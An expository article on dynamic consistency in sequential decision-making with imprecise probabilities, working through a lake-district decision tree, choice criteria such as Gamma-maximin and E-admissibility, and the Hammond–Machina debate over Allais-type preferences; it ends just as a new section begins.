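# Dynamic consistency with imprecise probabilities and utilities: when planning ahead and choosing step by step agree

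## Decision trees, plans and sets of probabilities

In a sequential decision problem, a person makes several choices in turn and learns something in between. Decision theory's two standard ways of solving such a problem are to choose a complete plan at the start or to leave each choice until it comes up. Authors use the term "dynamic consistency" differently, but loosely it means that the two methods agree, so that the plan that looked best at the start still looks best when the time comes to carry out its later steps. People who assign a single probability to every event and always pick the option with the highest expected utility get this agreement almost automatically. It is less assured for people whose probabilities or utilities are imprecise, meaning that their evidence or values only narrow the numbers down to a range.

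A decision tree is the usual diagram of a sequential problem, drawn from left to right in order of time. Squares mark decision nodes, where the person picks a branch, and circles mark chance nodes, where an uncertain event determines the next branch. Every path through the tree ends in a reward.

### A walk in the lake district

In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) use a small tree with most of the features of a larger one. A walker is going to the lake district tomorrow, where it may rain. She can take a waterproof or leave it at home. Before she sets out, she can buy today's newspaper, at a cost c, and read the forecast, which will predict either rain or dry weather.

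The rewards are in utiles, units of utility. With the waterproof, she gets 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, she gets 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. Buying the newspaper reduces her reward by c in every case.

The tree begins with a decision node for whether the walker buys the newspaper. If she buys it, a chance node for the forecast follows, then a decision node for the waterproof, then a chance node for the weather. If she does not, she goes straight to the waterproof decision and then the weather. The part of a tree that starts at a given node is a subtree. It must include a record of the events that led to that node, because the waterproof decisions after a forecast of rain and after a dry forecast have the same shape and rewards and differ only in the forecast. We also assume that the walker's choices do not affect the events, so leaving the waterproof at home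 does not make rain more likely.

A plan specifies what to do at every decision node that the walker may reach. The walker has six plans. In two of them, she skips the newspaper and either takes the waterproof or leaves it. In the other four, she buys the newspaper and chooses one action for a forecast of rain and one for a dry forecast. Once she has fixed a plan, only the forecast and the weather remain uncertain, so each plan yields a gamble, meaning a reward that depends on the true state of the world.

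The normal form treats the whole tree as one choice among these gambles. The walker compares the six plans at the start, picks one and follows it. In the extensive form, she decides about the newspaper now and about the waterproof when she reaches that node. Textbooks usually build expected utility into both definitions, but Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, leave it out. They define a normal form solution as a set of acceptable plans, and an extensive form solution as the tree with some branches deleted at the decision nodes, leaving at least one branch at each.

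Under these definitions, the two kinds of solution do not match one to one, because a set of plans can link choices at different nodes in a way that a pruned tree cannot. Suppose the walker, having bought the newspaper, finds exactly two plans acceptable: do what the forecast suggests, or do the opposite. To allow both, an extensive form solution must keep both branches at both nodes where she chooses whether to take the waterproof. But this also allows her to take it whatever the forecast, or leave it whatever the forecast, and she had ruled out both of those plans.

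Unlike the extensive form, the normal form also relies on the walker's resolve to keep to her plan, because she can reconsider when she reaches the waterproof decision. Huntley and Troffaes observe that one might accept the normal form only where a change of mind is impossible, for instance because the walker has left instructions for others to carry out. This difference would hardly matter if the two forms always gave the same answer.

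### Solving the tree twice

Suppose the forecast predicts rain with probability 0.6. After a forecast of rain, the probability of actual rain is 0.7, and after a dry forecast it is 0.2. The overall probability of rain is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The table lists the gamble of each plan for the normal form. Each column heading gives the forecast, then the weather, then the probability of that combination in brackets.

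| Plan | Rain, rain (0.42) | Rain, dry (0.18) | Dry, rain (0.08) | Dry, dry (0.32) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newspaper, take waterproof | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| No newspaper, leave it | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Buy, take it either way | 10 − c | 15 − c | 10 − c | 15 − c | 12.5 − c |
| Buy, leave it either way | 5 − c | 20 − c | 5 − c | 20 − c | 12.5 − c |
| Buy, take it only if the forecast is rain | 10 − c | 15 − c | 5 − c | 20 − c | 13.7 − c |
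| Buy, take it only if the forecast is dry | 5 − c | 20 − c | 10 − c | 15 − c | 11.3 − c |

Among the plans in which the walker buys the newspaper, following its advice is best. This plan beats the plans without a newspaper when 13.7 − c > 12.5, or c < 1.2. At c = 1.2 the walker is indifferent.

The second method, backward induction, starts at the right-hand end of the tree. If the walker has bought the newspaper and it predicts rain, taking the waterproof is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 − c = 11.5 − c and leaving it is worth 9.5 − c, so she would take it. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 14 − c and leaving it 17 − c, so she would leave it. She replaces each of these nodes with the value of its best branch, which makes buying the newspaper worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 − c = 13.7 − c. If she doesn't buy it, the two actions tie at 12.5. She therefore buys the newspaper if c is below 1.2,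 the same threshold as before.

The agreement comes from the law of total expectation. Write Z for the gamble of some plan that buys the newspaper, S1 for a forecast of rain and S2 for a dry one. Then

E(Z) = p(S1) E(Z | S1) + p(S2) E(Z | S2).

The first term depends only on what the plan does after S1, and the second only on what it does after S2. The walker can combine any action after one forecast with any action after the other, so she maximizes the sum by maximizing each conditional expectation separately, which is what backward induction does. The same argument works at every chance node of a larger tree.

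It needs the weights p(S1) and p(S2) to be positive. If the newspaper were certain to predict rain, a plan's instructions for a dry forecast would not affect its expected utility. The normal form would then allow a foolish instruction for that case as well as a sensible one, while backward induction, given a probability of rain after a dry forecast, would still rule out the foolish one.

In applied work, this threshold is called the expected value of sample information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) defines it as the expected utility of choosing after seeing the data minus the expected utility of the best choice without them, which here is 13.7 − 12.5 = 1.2. A perfect forecast would let the walker get 10 whenever it rained and 20 whenever it was dry, an average of 15, so it would be worth 15 − 12.5 = 2.5. The newspaper is worth a little under half of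 that.

Backward induction is also much less work than comparing every plan. If every path through a tree has at least n decision nodes, each with two or more branches, there are at least 2^n plans, and often far more. A person with one probability distribution never has to list them.

### Credal sets and lower previsions

The calculation used three exact probabilities, but a walker might reasonably say that the evidence doesn't support that precision. She might believe that the forecast is right more often than not but have no grounds for choosing between 0.7 and 0.65.

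The standard remedy is to represent her beliefs by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that is usually closed and convex. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has complete and precise opinions, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

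Daniel Ellsberg's urn example is part of the case for such sets. The urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set in which red has probability 1/3 and blue has any probability from 0 to 2/3 allows both choices, if the person dislikes bets whose chances are unknown. There is some dispute about how common this pattern is among experimental subjects.

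Each distribution in the credal set gives a gamble an expected value. The lowest is the gamble's lower prevision and the highest is its upper prevision. With a prize of 1, a bet on red has lower and upper previsions of 1/3, while a bet on blue has a lower prevision of 0 and an upper prevision of 2/3. The word "prevision" comes from Bruno de Finetti, who read an expectation as the price a person considers fair for a gamble. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, describe how Cedric Smith suggested that the approach could cover probabilities that are not precisely determined, how Peter Williams gave axioms for the idea, and how Williams's work went largely unnoticed until Peter Walley built a general theory on it. On Walley's reading, a person is willing to buy a gamble at any price below its lower prevision. All of this assumes a linear utility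 scale, on which a second utile is worth as much as the first.

When new evidence arrives, every member of the committee updates separately by Bayes' rule. If the person learns that an event A has occurred, a distribution p gives a gamble Z the conditional expectation

E(Z | A) = (the sum of Z(ω) p(ω) over the states ω in A) ÷ p(A).

The conditional lower prevision is the lowest of these numbers over the credal set. The formula is defined only when p(A) is above zero, so Huntley and Troffaes assume that every distribution in the set gives every state a positive probability.

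Suppose someone draws a marble from the urn and truthfully reports that it is not yellow. A committee member who gave blue the probability b now gives red the probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + b), which is 1 if b = 0 and 1/3 if b = 2/3. The members all gave red the probability 1/3 before the report, but their probabilities for red now range from 1/3 to 1.

### Four criteria on one coin

With a single probability distribution, the rule "choose the highest expected utility" is enough to determine which gambles are acceptable. A credal set gives each gamble a range of expected utilities, so the person needs a further rule. Such a rule is called a choice function. Given any finite set of gambles and any event the person has learned, it returns a non-empty subset of acceptable gambles. Four choice functions are in common use.

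- Gamma-maximin picks the gamble with the highest lower prevision. Economists call it maxmin expected utility, after Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.
- Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects a gamble only if some one alternative has higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility, due to Isaac Levi, accepts a gamble if it maximises expected value under at least one distribution in the set.
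- Interval dominance rejects a gamble if its upper prevision is below the lower prevision of some alternative.

All four reduce to maximising expected utility when the set contains a single distribution. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example in which all four give different results. A person must choose among six gambles on one coin toss, knowing only that the probability of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Each gamble's expected value is linear in p, so its lower and upper previsions are its expected values at the two ends of that interval.

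| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lower prevision | Upper prevision | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
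| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance |

Gamma-maximin uses only the column of lower previsions and selects gamble 5, which pays 2.35 for certain. Interval dominance discards only gamble 4, because its upper prevision, 2.30, is less than 2.35.

Maximality also discards gamble 6. The difference between gambles 1 and 6 is 0.3 − 0.4p, which is still 0.02 when p is 0.7, so gamble 1 is better whatever the true probability. Interval dominance keeps gamble 6 because it compares gamble 1's worst case with gamble 6's best case, which occur at different values of p.

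E-admissibility also discards gamble 5. Gamble 2 has the highest expected value when p is at most 0.4, gamble 3 when p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and gamble 1 when p is higher. Gamble 5 never has the highest expected value, although no single rival beats it at every value of p. Gamma-maximin therefore chooses a gamble, the safest on the list, that no member of the committee would rank first.

Some of these relations hold in general. If a gamble is best under some distribution, no other gamble is better under every distribution, so every E-admissible gamble is maximal. If one gamble's worst case exceeds another's best case, the first is better under every distribution, so no maximal gamble is ruled out by interval dominance. The Gamma-maximin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible, as gamble 5 shows.

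Suppose the person can randomise, taking gamble 2 with probability 1/5 and gamble 3 with probability 4/5. The expected payoff is 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 on heads and 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 on tails, while gamble 5 yields only 2.35. Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt that gamble 5 should count as acceptable, and so as a point in favour of E-admissibility over maximality. The two criteria agree when there are only two options or when every randomised mixture of the options is available.

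With the same numbers, Gamma-maximin also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two options with a third, in the same proportions, should never reverse the preference between them. It ranks gamble 5 above both gamble 2 and gamble 3, but ranks the mixture of those two above gamble 5. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain that Gamma-maximin gives up independence but provides a full ranking that doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, while E-admissibility satisfies independence but provides no ranking. They also prove that Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all avoid sure loss, meaning that bets a person would accept one at a time, in preference to not betting, never add up to a guaranteed loss.

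When a criterion accepts several gambles, they need not be equally good. If both payoffs of gamble 1 rise by a hundredth of a utile, both gambles remain acceptable, whereas under expected utility that increase would break any tie. As the evidence improves and the credal set shrinks, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance never accept more gambles than before. Gamma-maximin, by contrast, usually selects a single gamble even in complete ignorance, and critics object that it depends only on the worst case.

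### Why the agreement may be lost

In the lake district example, a single distribution was used both to rank the walker's actions after each forecast and to weight the forecasts against each other. With a credal set, neither the ranking nor the weighting is unique, and the price at which the newspaper is worth buying need not be a single number (for the walker under maximality it becomes a range). Iskandar distinguishes what the information is worth to someone who follows a stated criterion from the range of its ordinary expected value across the set. The two coincide when there is only one distribution. Under Gamma-maximin, the information's worth can lie above that entire range. Maximality and E-admissibility give no single figure until the analyst adds a convention for choosing among the acceptable options.

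The law of total expectation still holds for every distribution in the set. The trouble lies in the step from the members to the whole. Write L for the lower prevision, and take a plan with gamble Z that continues after one of two events, S1 or S2. Each p in the set satisfies

E(Z) = p(S1) E(Z | S1) + p(S2) E(Z | S2) ≥ p(S1) L(Z | S1) + p(S2) L(Z | S2),

because no member's conditional expectation can be below the lowest one. Taking the minimum over the set on both sides shows that L(Z), the value of the plan at the start, is at least as high as the value built up from the worst cases on the separate branches. For the two to be equal, a single member has to be the most pessimistic one after S1 and after S2, and must also weight the two events in the least favourable way. Often no member does all of this. The value at the start then exceeds the value built up backwards, and since the gap can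 be larger for one plan than for another, the two methods may put the plans in a different order.

E-admissibility has a related problem. At the start, a plan is acceptable if a single distribution in the set makes the whole plan best. At two separate decision nodes, however, each choice may be acceptable under a different distribution, even if no single distribution in the set supports both. Interval dominance already compares expected utilities from different distributions within a single choice, and in a tree it can do so at each decision node.

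Statisticians meet the same problem when they choose a procedure before seeing the data and reconsider it afterwards. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) compares Gamma-minimax choice (Gamma-maximin with losses in place of gains) before and after seeing the data, using the joint distributions that each version guards against. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out criteria that include one recent proposal for removing the inconsistency as a special case. For which criteria and credal sets does the plan a person would choose at the start match the choices they would make one at a time?

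## What Hammond and Machina meant by dynamic consistency

On the strictest view, only expected utility is dynamically consistent. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived expected utility from requirements on how people behave in decision trees, without first assuming that they have a preference ranking. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that the derivation assumes something that anyone who rejects expected utility would also reject. Their dispute is mostly about risk, where the probabilities are known, but if Hammond's argument is sound, it also counts against credal sets.

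### Hammond's premises

Hammond starts from a behaviour norm, which assigns a non-empty set of acceptable moves to every decision node of every tree. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he restates the argument for trees with known probabilities and places three requirements on such a norm.

Hammond requires the norm to cover every finite tree that can be built from a given set of consequences, including trees that nobody is likely to face. He calls this an unrestricted domain, and he argues for it on the grounds that a complete theory should be able to handle hypothetical problems too.

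The norm must also recommend the same moves at a node whether the node is part of a large tree or the subtree containing it is treated as a separate tree. Hammond calls this consistency and considers it almost tautological. A person who has reached a node faces only the subtree that starts there, so a different recommendation in the larger tree would not apply. If the person made a resolution earlier and cares about keeping it, Hammond says the description of the consequences should include whether they kept it. Work on imprecise probabilities has a closely related requirement called subtree perfectness.

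The remaining requirement is consequentialism. Write F(T) for the set of lotteries over consequences that the plans in a tree T make available, and Φ(T) for the lotteries a person can end up with if she makes only acceptable moves. Then

if F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

Under Hammond's consequentialism, the shape of a tree matters only through the lotteries it offers. This condition is strong enough to imply that the normal form and the extensive form lead to the same lotteries, because redrawing a tree as a single choice among its plans doesn't change the lotteries it offers.

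Critics of consequentialism in ethics object that more matters about an act than its results. Hammond answers by counting whatever else matters, such as rights or who performed the act, as part of the consequences. He accepts that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies the domain of consequences, and he would rather argue about what belongs in that domain.

Hammond also prunes every branch with probability zero. Otherwise any move on such a branch would count as acceptable, like the walker's foolish instruction for a forecast that cannot occur. Consistency would then make the move acceptable in the subtree alone. Since any choice could sit on a zero-probability branch, the norm would permit every choice.

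### From trees to a ranking

If only the available lotteries matter, the norm defines a choice function C, which picks the acceptable lotteries from any finite set. To see why C must follow a ranking, take a set G of lotteries and a smaller set F inside it. Build a tree whose first decision node offers each lottery in G that is not in F, plus one branch leading to a second decision node, which offers the lotteries in F. The whole tree offers G, so its acceptable lotteries are C(G). By consistency, the acceptable lotteries at the second node are C(F). If the move to the second node is acceptable, everything in C(F) is therefore in C(G), and nothing else from F is. If that move is not acceptable, C(G) contains nothing from F. Hence

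if C(G) contains any member of F, then C(F) is exactly the part of C(G) that lies in F.

A choice function C with this property always picks the best options in a complete and transitive ranking. The ranking is complete because C picks something from every pair. To see that it is transitive, suppose that p is acceptable from {p, q} and q is acceptable from {q, r}. By the property, if r is acceptable from {p, q, r}, then so is q, and if q is acceptable from that set, then so is p. At least one of the three must be acceptable, so p is. It is therefore also acceptable from {p, r}.

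Maximality fails at this step, as gambles 1, 5 (the sure 2.35) and 6 from the earlier table of coin gambles show. When only gambles 5 and 6 are available, maximality permits both, since neither has the higher expected value at every possible probability of heads. Adding gamble 1 rules out gamble 6 but not gamble 5. So if a person can either take gamble 1 or go on to choose between the other two, maximality permits gamble 6 at the later node but excludes it when all three are compared at once.

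Independence needs a different tree. With probability α, greater than zero, a chance node leads to a choice between p and q. Otherwise it leads to a lottery r. By consistency, the person chooses between p and q here as she would if they were all she had ever faced. By consequentialism, her behaviour in the tree must match a direct choice between the two overall lotteries. So

p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

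In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) take the same step with two trees, one with the chance node and one without.

If an uncertain event replaces the chance node, the same reasoning gives Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcome when an event does not occur, that outcome cannot affect how the options are ranked. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, points out that the conclusions rule out options a person cannot compare, preferences of the kind Machina defends, and the use of a range of probabilities in place of a single distribution.

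These conditions do not yet imply expected utility. Hammond gives an example with three possible consequences, in which a person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability of the first, however small the difference. She compares the probabilities of the second only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, but no utility function represents it. Hammond excludes such rankings by adding a continuity condition. If a move is acceptable in each of a sequence of trees that differ only in their probabilities, and those probabilities approach positive limits, the move must also be acceptable in the limiting tree.

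The person in the example violates continuity. Suppose one lottery gives the first consequence with probability 1/2 + 1/m and the third otherwise, while a rival gives the first and second consequences with probability 1/2 each. She chooses the first lottery for every m, but in the limit, where its probability of the first consequence is exactly 1/2, she chooses the rival. If continuity is added to the other requirements, the norm must maximise the expected value of some utility function. The other requirements alone imply only an ordering that satisfies independence, since every such ordering meets them all.

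### An Allais problem in two stages

Etchart (2002) uses the term "non-expected utility" only for preferences that form a continuous ranking but violate independence. Gamma-maximin belongs in this group, but maximality doesn't because it doesn't produce a ranking. The standard example of preferences that violate independence, due to Maurice Allais, uses only known probabilities. Lotito presents Howard Raiffa's two-stage version of it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

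An agent draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is white, she may choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If it is orange, she receives $1 million in one version of the problem and nothing in the other. Before the draw, she has two options in each version, which makes four in total.

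| Orange prize and plan for a white ball | White, lottery would win (0.10) | White, lottery would lose (0.01) | Orange (0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million; take the sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 million; take the lottery | $5 million | 0 | $1 million |
| Nothing; take the lottery | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing; take the sure million | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |

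Most people who choose between such prospects directly prefer the first row to the second and the third row to the fourth. No utility function fits both preferences. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, that of $1 million be 1 and that of $5 million be v. The first preference requires 1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so v must be below 1.1. The second requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1.

With times added to the problem, the agent announces at 8:55 what she'll do if the ball is white, draws at 9:00, and, if the ball is white, chooses at 9:05. If she prefers the sure million to the lottery when nothing else is at stake, she abandons her plan in the version where the orange prize is nothing. She announces the lottery at 8:55, because she prefers the third row to the fourth, but at 9:05 she faces a plain choice between the sure million and the lottery, so she takes the million. If she instead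 prefers the lottery when nothing else is at stake, she abandons her plan in the other version, where she announces the sure million and then takes the lottery. Whichever she prefers, she abandons her plan in one of the two trees.

Changing one's mind isn't always harmful, but it leads to a sure loss in a related tree that the philosopher Edward McClennen built from an example by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. She can enter a tree that gives her nothing with 66 percent probability and otherwise lets her choose between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. If she declines, she gets $2,401 with 34 percent probability and $1 with 66 percent probability.

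She enters, planning to take the chance of $2,500, because that plan gives her a 33 percent chance of $2,500 overall and the extra dollar is too small to change her ranking. But if she reaches the choice, she takes the $2,400. She therefore has a 34 percent chance of $2,400 overall and otherwise gets nothing, which is a dollar less in every case than if she had declined.

Hammond now bases his argument on foreseeable mistakes of this sort. He proves that a family of preferences can guide behaviour in every finite tree without such regrets if and only if each preference is a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and the family satisfies the sure-thing principle.

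### Machina's reply

The agent abandons her plan only because, at 9:05, she treats what is left of the tree as a new problem. Machina calls this assumption consequentialism and argues that it reintroduces independence. Gul and Lantto quote his description of it as "a dynamic version of the very separability" that people with these preferences reject. Someone who cares about how the parts of a lottery combine has no reason to stop caring when one part has failed to happen. In Machina's account, a risk she has borne is gone in the sense that she has consumed it, but it still affects how she values what comes next.

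His agent therefore carries the closed branches with her. Lotito sets out the calculation. Let V be the function that ranks whole lotteries at the start. At 9:05, if the orange prize was nothing, the agent compares

V(0.11 chance of the lottery, 0.89 chance of nothing) with V(0.11 chance of $1 million, 0.89 chance of nothing),

although she already knows that the ball is white. These are the third and fourth rows of the table, so she takes the lottery, as she said she would. If the orange prize was $1 million, she compares the second row with the first and takes the sure million. She makes both of Allais's choices and keeps to both plans. She also escapes the loss of a dollar in McClennen's tree, because she sticks with the chance of $2,500.

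Machina drops the premise that Hammond calls consistency. Machina's agent satisfies Hammond's consequentialism, since the lotteries she ends up with depend only on the lotteries available at the start. But at the node with the white ball, she may behave differently from someone who faces the same choice on its own. Much of the later confusion comes from the two uses of "consequentialism". Outside Hammond's work, the word now usually has Machina's meaning, that choice in a subtree ignores branches that can no longer occur.

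In Hammond's favor, the agent can no longer draw an orange ball at 9:05, so it does look odd for her choice to depend on what that ball would have paid. She chooses the lottery if it would have paid nothing, and the sure million if it would have paid a million. Savage made Allais's choices himself and later decided that they were a mistake. Hammond quotes Savage's comparison with a man who buys a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference looks trifling. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

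Machina's approach also doesn't specify where the decision tree begins. Everyone has been taking risks since childhood, and the choice at 9:05 may depend on which of those past risks the agent counts.

Yet sometimes the past matters. In one of Machina's examples, a mother with a single treat would rather toss a coin than hand it to either child. Once the coin has landed, she has good reason to give the treat to the winner and not toss again, though she would toss if she faced the problem anew. Hammond can reply that "receives the treat after a fair toss" is a different consequence from "receives the treat". This solves the case but makes his premise of an unrestricted domain harder to defend. Such a domain includes trees with any consequence at any end point, so it would include a tree in which a child receives the treat after a fair toss and nobody has tossed a coin. If such trees make no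 sense and Hammond gives them up, his derivations of the ranking and of independence may lack trees they need. The same redescription would also reconcile Allais's choices with independence, if winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just winning nothing.

Gul and Lantto look for a position between these two. They reason that if closed branches matter because of disappointment or elation, those branches should stop mattering where neither feeling has any basis. So if a lottery was among the best available at the start, and a later node still offers it and adds no new options, choosing it at that node should be acceptable. They call this weak consequentialism. They also consider a condition that makes backward induction workable, which they illustrate with a journey to work. If "drive in rain, cycle in sun" and "take the bus in rain, walk in sun" are both best, then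 "drive in rain, walk in sun" must be best too.

Gul and Lantto prove that each of these conditions is equivalent to betweenness for agents whose choices in trees follow one continuous ranking of lotteries and who prefer better prizes to worse ones. Betweenness is weaker than independence, since it requires only that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Some preferences that satisfy betweenness are compatible with Allais's choices. So Machina is right that planning ahead doesn't require a person to maximize expected utility, but anyone who wants to solve a tree piece by piece has to accept part of what Hammond requires.

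Gamma-maximin fails the journey-to-work condition. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and then bets on blue or on yellow in Ellsberg's urn, for a prize of 1. The plan "blue after heads, yellow after tails" has an expected value of 1/3 whatever the proportion of blue to yellow, and so does the reverse plan, so both are optimal. But "blue after heads, blue after tails", which takes the heads bet from the first plan and the tails bet from the second, is not optimal, because its lower prevision is 0.

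### McClennen's three conditions

In a 1990 book, McClennen divided Hammond's argument into parts to see which part each kind of agent gives up. His definitions, as Lotito reports them, depend on three ways of judging the plans still open at a later node: whether they continue a plan that was acceptable at the start, whether the agent finds them acceptable on reaching the node, and whether she would find them acceptable if the subtree were a new problem with no history.

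Plan reduction requires that, at the start of the tree, a plan is acceptable exactly when the lottery it yields is acceptable among all the lotteries on offer. McClennen splits this condition in two. The first part is the same requirement, restricted to trees in which the agent settles everything with one initial choice. The second, which he calls normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, requires a plan to be acceptable in the original tree exactly when it is acceptable in the version with one initial choice.

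Dynamic consistency requires that the plans an agent finds acceptable when she reaches a node are the continuations of the plans she accepted at the start, as long as at least one of those plans reaches the node. Separability requires that she finds the same plans acceptable at the node as she would in a new problem starting there. The table compares these terms with Hammond's and Machina's.

| Requirement | Hammond | Machina | McClennen |
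|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lotteries on offer matter, not the shape of the tree | Consequentialism | Reduction | Plan reduction |
| Closed branches do not matter | Consistency | Consequentialism | Separability |
| Later choices carry out the plan | No separate premise | Dynamic consistency | Dynamic consistency |

Hammond needs no separate premise in the last row because he infers the solution of a tree from the agent's behaviour, so she has no prior plan to depart from. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* follows a similar division by the economist Robin Cubitt and derives all three conditions from one consequentialist hypothesis that covers subtrees as well as whole trees.

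Anyone who makes Allais's choices must break at least one of the three. Suppose again that the agent prefers the sure million to the lottery when nothing else is at stake.

| Agent | Condition she breaks | White ball, orange prize of nothing | White ball, orange prize of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Dynamic consistency | Plans the lottery, takes the million | Plans and takes the million |
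| Sophisticated | Plan reduction | Plans and takes the million | Plans and takes the million |
| Resolute | Separability | Plans and takes the lottery | Plans and takes the million |

The sophisticated agent predicts what she will do at 9:05 and removes any plan she would not carry out. She accepts the link between plans and lotteries in a tree with one initial choice, but denies that the same plans are acceptable when she chooses step by step. In McClennen's other tree, she declines to enter and receives the lottery with the extra dollar. She avoids the myopic agent's loss, but does worse than the resolute agent by her own initial ranking. McClennen himself proposed the resolute agent, whom Lotito regards as substantially the same as Machina's agent.

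### From risk to ambiguity

*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill 2018) describes how critics have used the same conflict against models of ambiguity, in which the probabilities are unknown, unlike in Allais's problem.

Suppose two gambles, f and g, pay the same as each other if an event E does not occur. Dynamic consistency requires that a person prefer f to g now if and only if she would prefer f to g after learning E. Consequentialism, in Machina's sense, requires that her preference after learning E not depend on what the gambles would have paid otherwise. If the common payoff outside E changes, her later preference stays the same, so her present one must too. This is the sure-thing principle. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, uses axioms of this kind to derive both expected utility and Bayesian updating without taking probabilities as given.

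Ellsberg's urn shows the conflict. Someone draws a marble and truthfully reports whether it is yellow. If it is, a Gamma-maximin agent receives 1. If it isn't, she can bet on red or on blue, and she receives 1 if she is right. At the start she plans to bet on blue. That plan has a lower prevision of 2/3, because blue and yellow together make up two-thirds of the urn, while the plan to bet on red has a lower prevision of 1/3. Once she hears that the marble is not yellow, the lower prevision is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so she bets on red. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red from the start.

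Giving up the sure-thing principle is not enough to allow a credal set. In *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, Epstein and Le Breton (1993) keep Savage's other axioms and add dynamic consistency. They find that a person's beliefs must still be a single probability distribution, which she updates by Bayes' rule. She may treat known risks as Allais's subjects do, but she can't show Ellsberg's pattern.

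These results apply directly to Gamma-maximin because it provides a complete ranking, but an agent with an incomplete ranking can avoid them. In a model by Truman Bewley, a person prefers one gamble to another only when it has a higher expected value under every distribution in her set. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) notes that, in this model, dynamic consistency is equivalent to updating each distribution separately by Bayes' rule. If f and g pay the same outside E, then for each distribution p the difference between their expected values now is p(E) times the difference after learning E. When p(E) is positive for every p in the set, the two differences always have the same sign, so f is better than g under every distribution now exactly when it is better under every updated distribution.

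Hill (2020) also defends models with complete rankings, by questioning how economists state dynamic consistency. In his view, a person's preferences over plans should agree with her preferences in the contingencies she is planning for. He argues that the standard versions of the condition get this wrong, and that a better one removes the conflict. If he is right, the proofs still hold, but they rule out something other than what people found attractive about dynamic consistency.

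### Different uses of the term

The term "dynamically consistent" can describe a plan, a pair of preference rankings or two ways of solving a decision tree. Siniscalchi (2011) uses it to mean that a course of action a person judges optimal at one decision point should remain optimal for her later. He notes that Bayesian updating ensures this for an expected utility maximiser only if her attitudes to risk stay the same.

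Plans can also fail when there is no uncertainty. Lotito retells Hammond's 1976 example of a person who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. Her second choice is never to start, and her last is to become addicted. Once she has started, she prefers continuing to stopping. Her tastes have changed, although she has learned nothing new. Lotito also finds a much weaker notion of consistency in Hammond's 1982 papers, under which nobody can be inconsistent because every sequence of choices carries out some plan.

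Researchers who study ambiguity more often use the term for the link between present and later preferences, as in the argument about f and g. That link can hold even if no one has made a plan. Some also apply the term to a credal set itself, if its worst-case expectations can be calculated branch by branch.

Agreement between the normal form and the extensive form is a separate condition. A sophisticated agent always follows her plan, but in McClennen's tree she declines to enter, whereas in the normal form she would choose the 33 percent chance of $2,500. Bewley's unanimous preferences meet the condition on present and later rankings, but a person who chooses by maximality can still depart from her plan. Maximality rejects a gamble only when another available option is unanimously preferred to it. She can continue to the second node of the coin tree intending to take the sure 2.35 and then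 find that the gamble she had ruled out is acceptable again.

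## Which choice criteria give the same answer both ways

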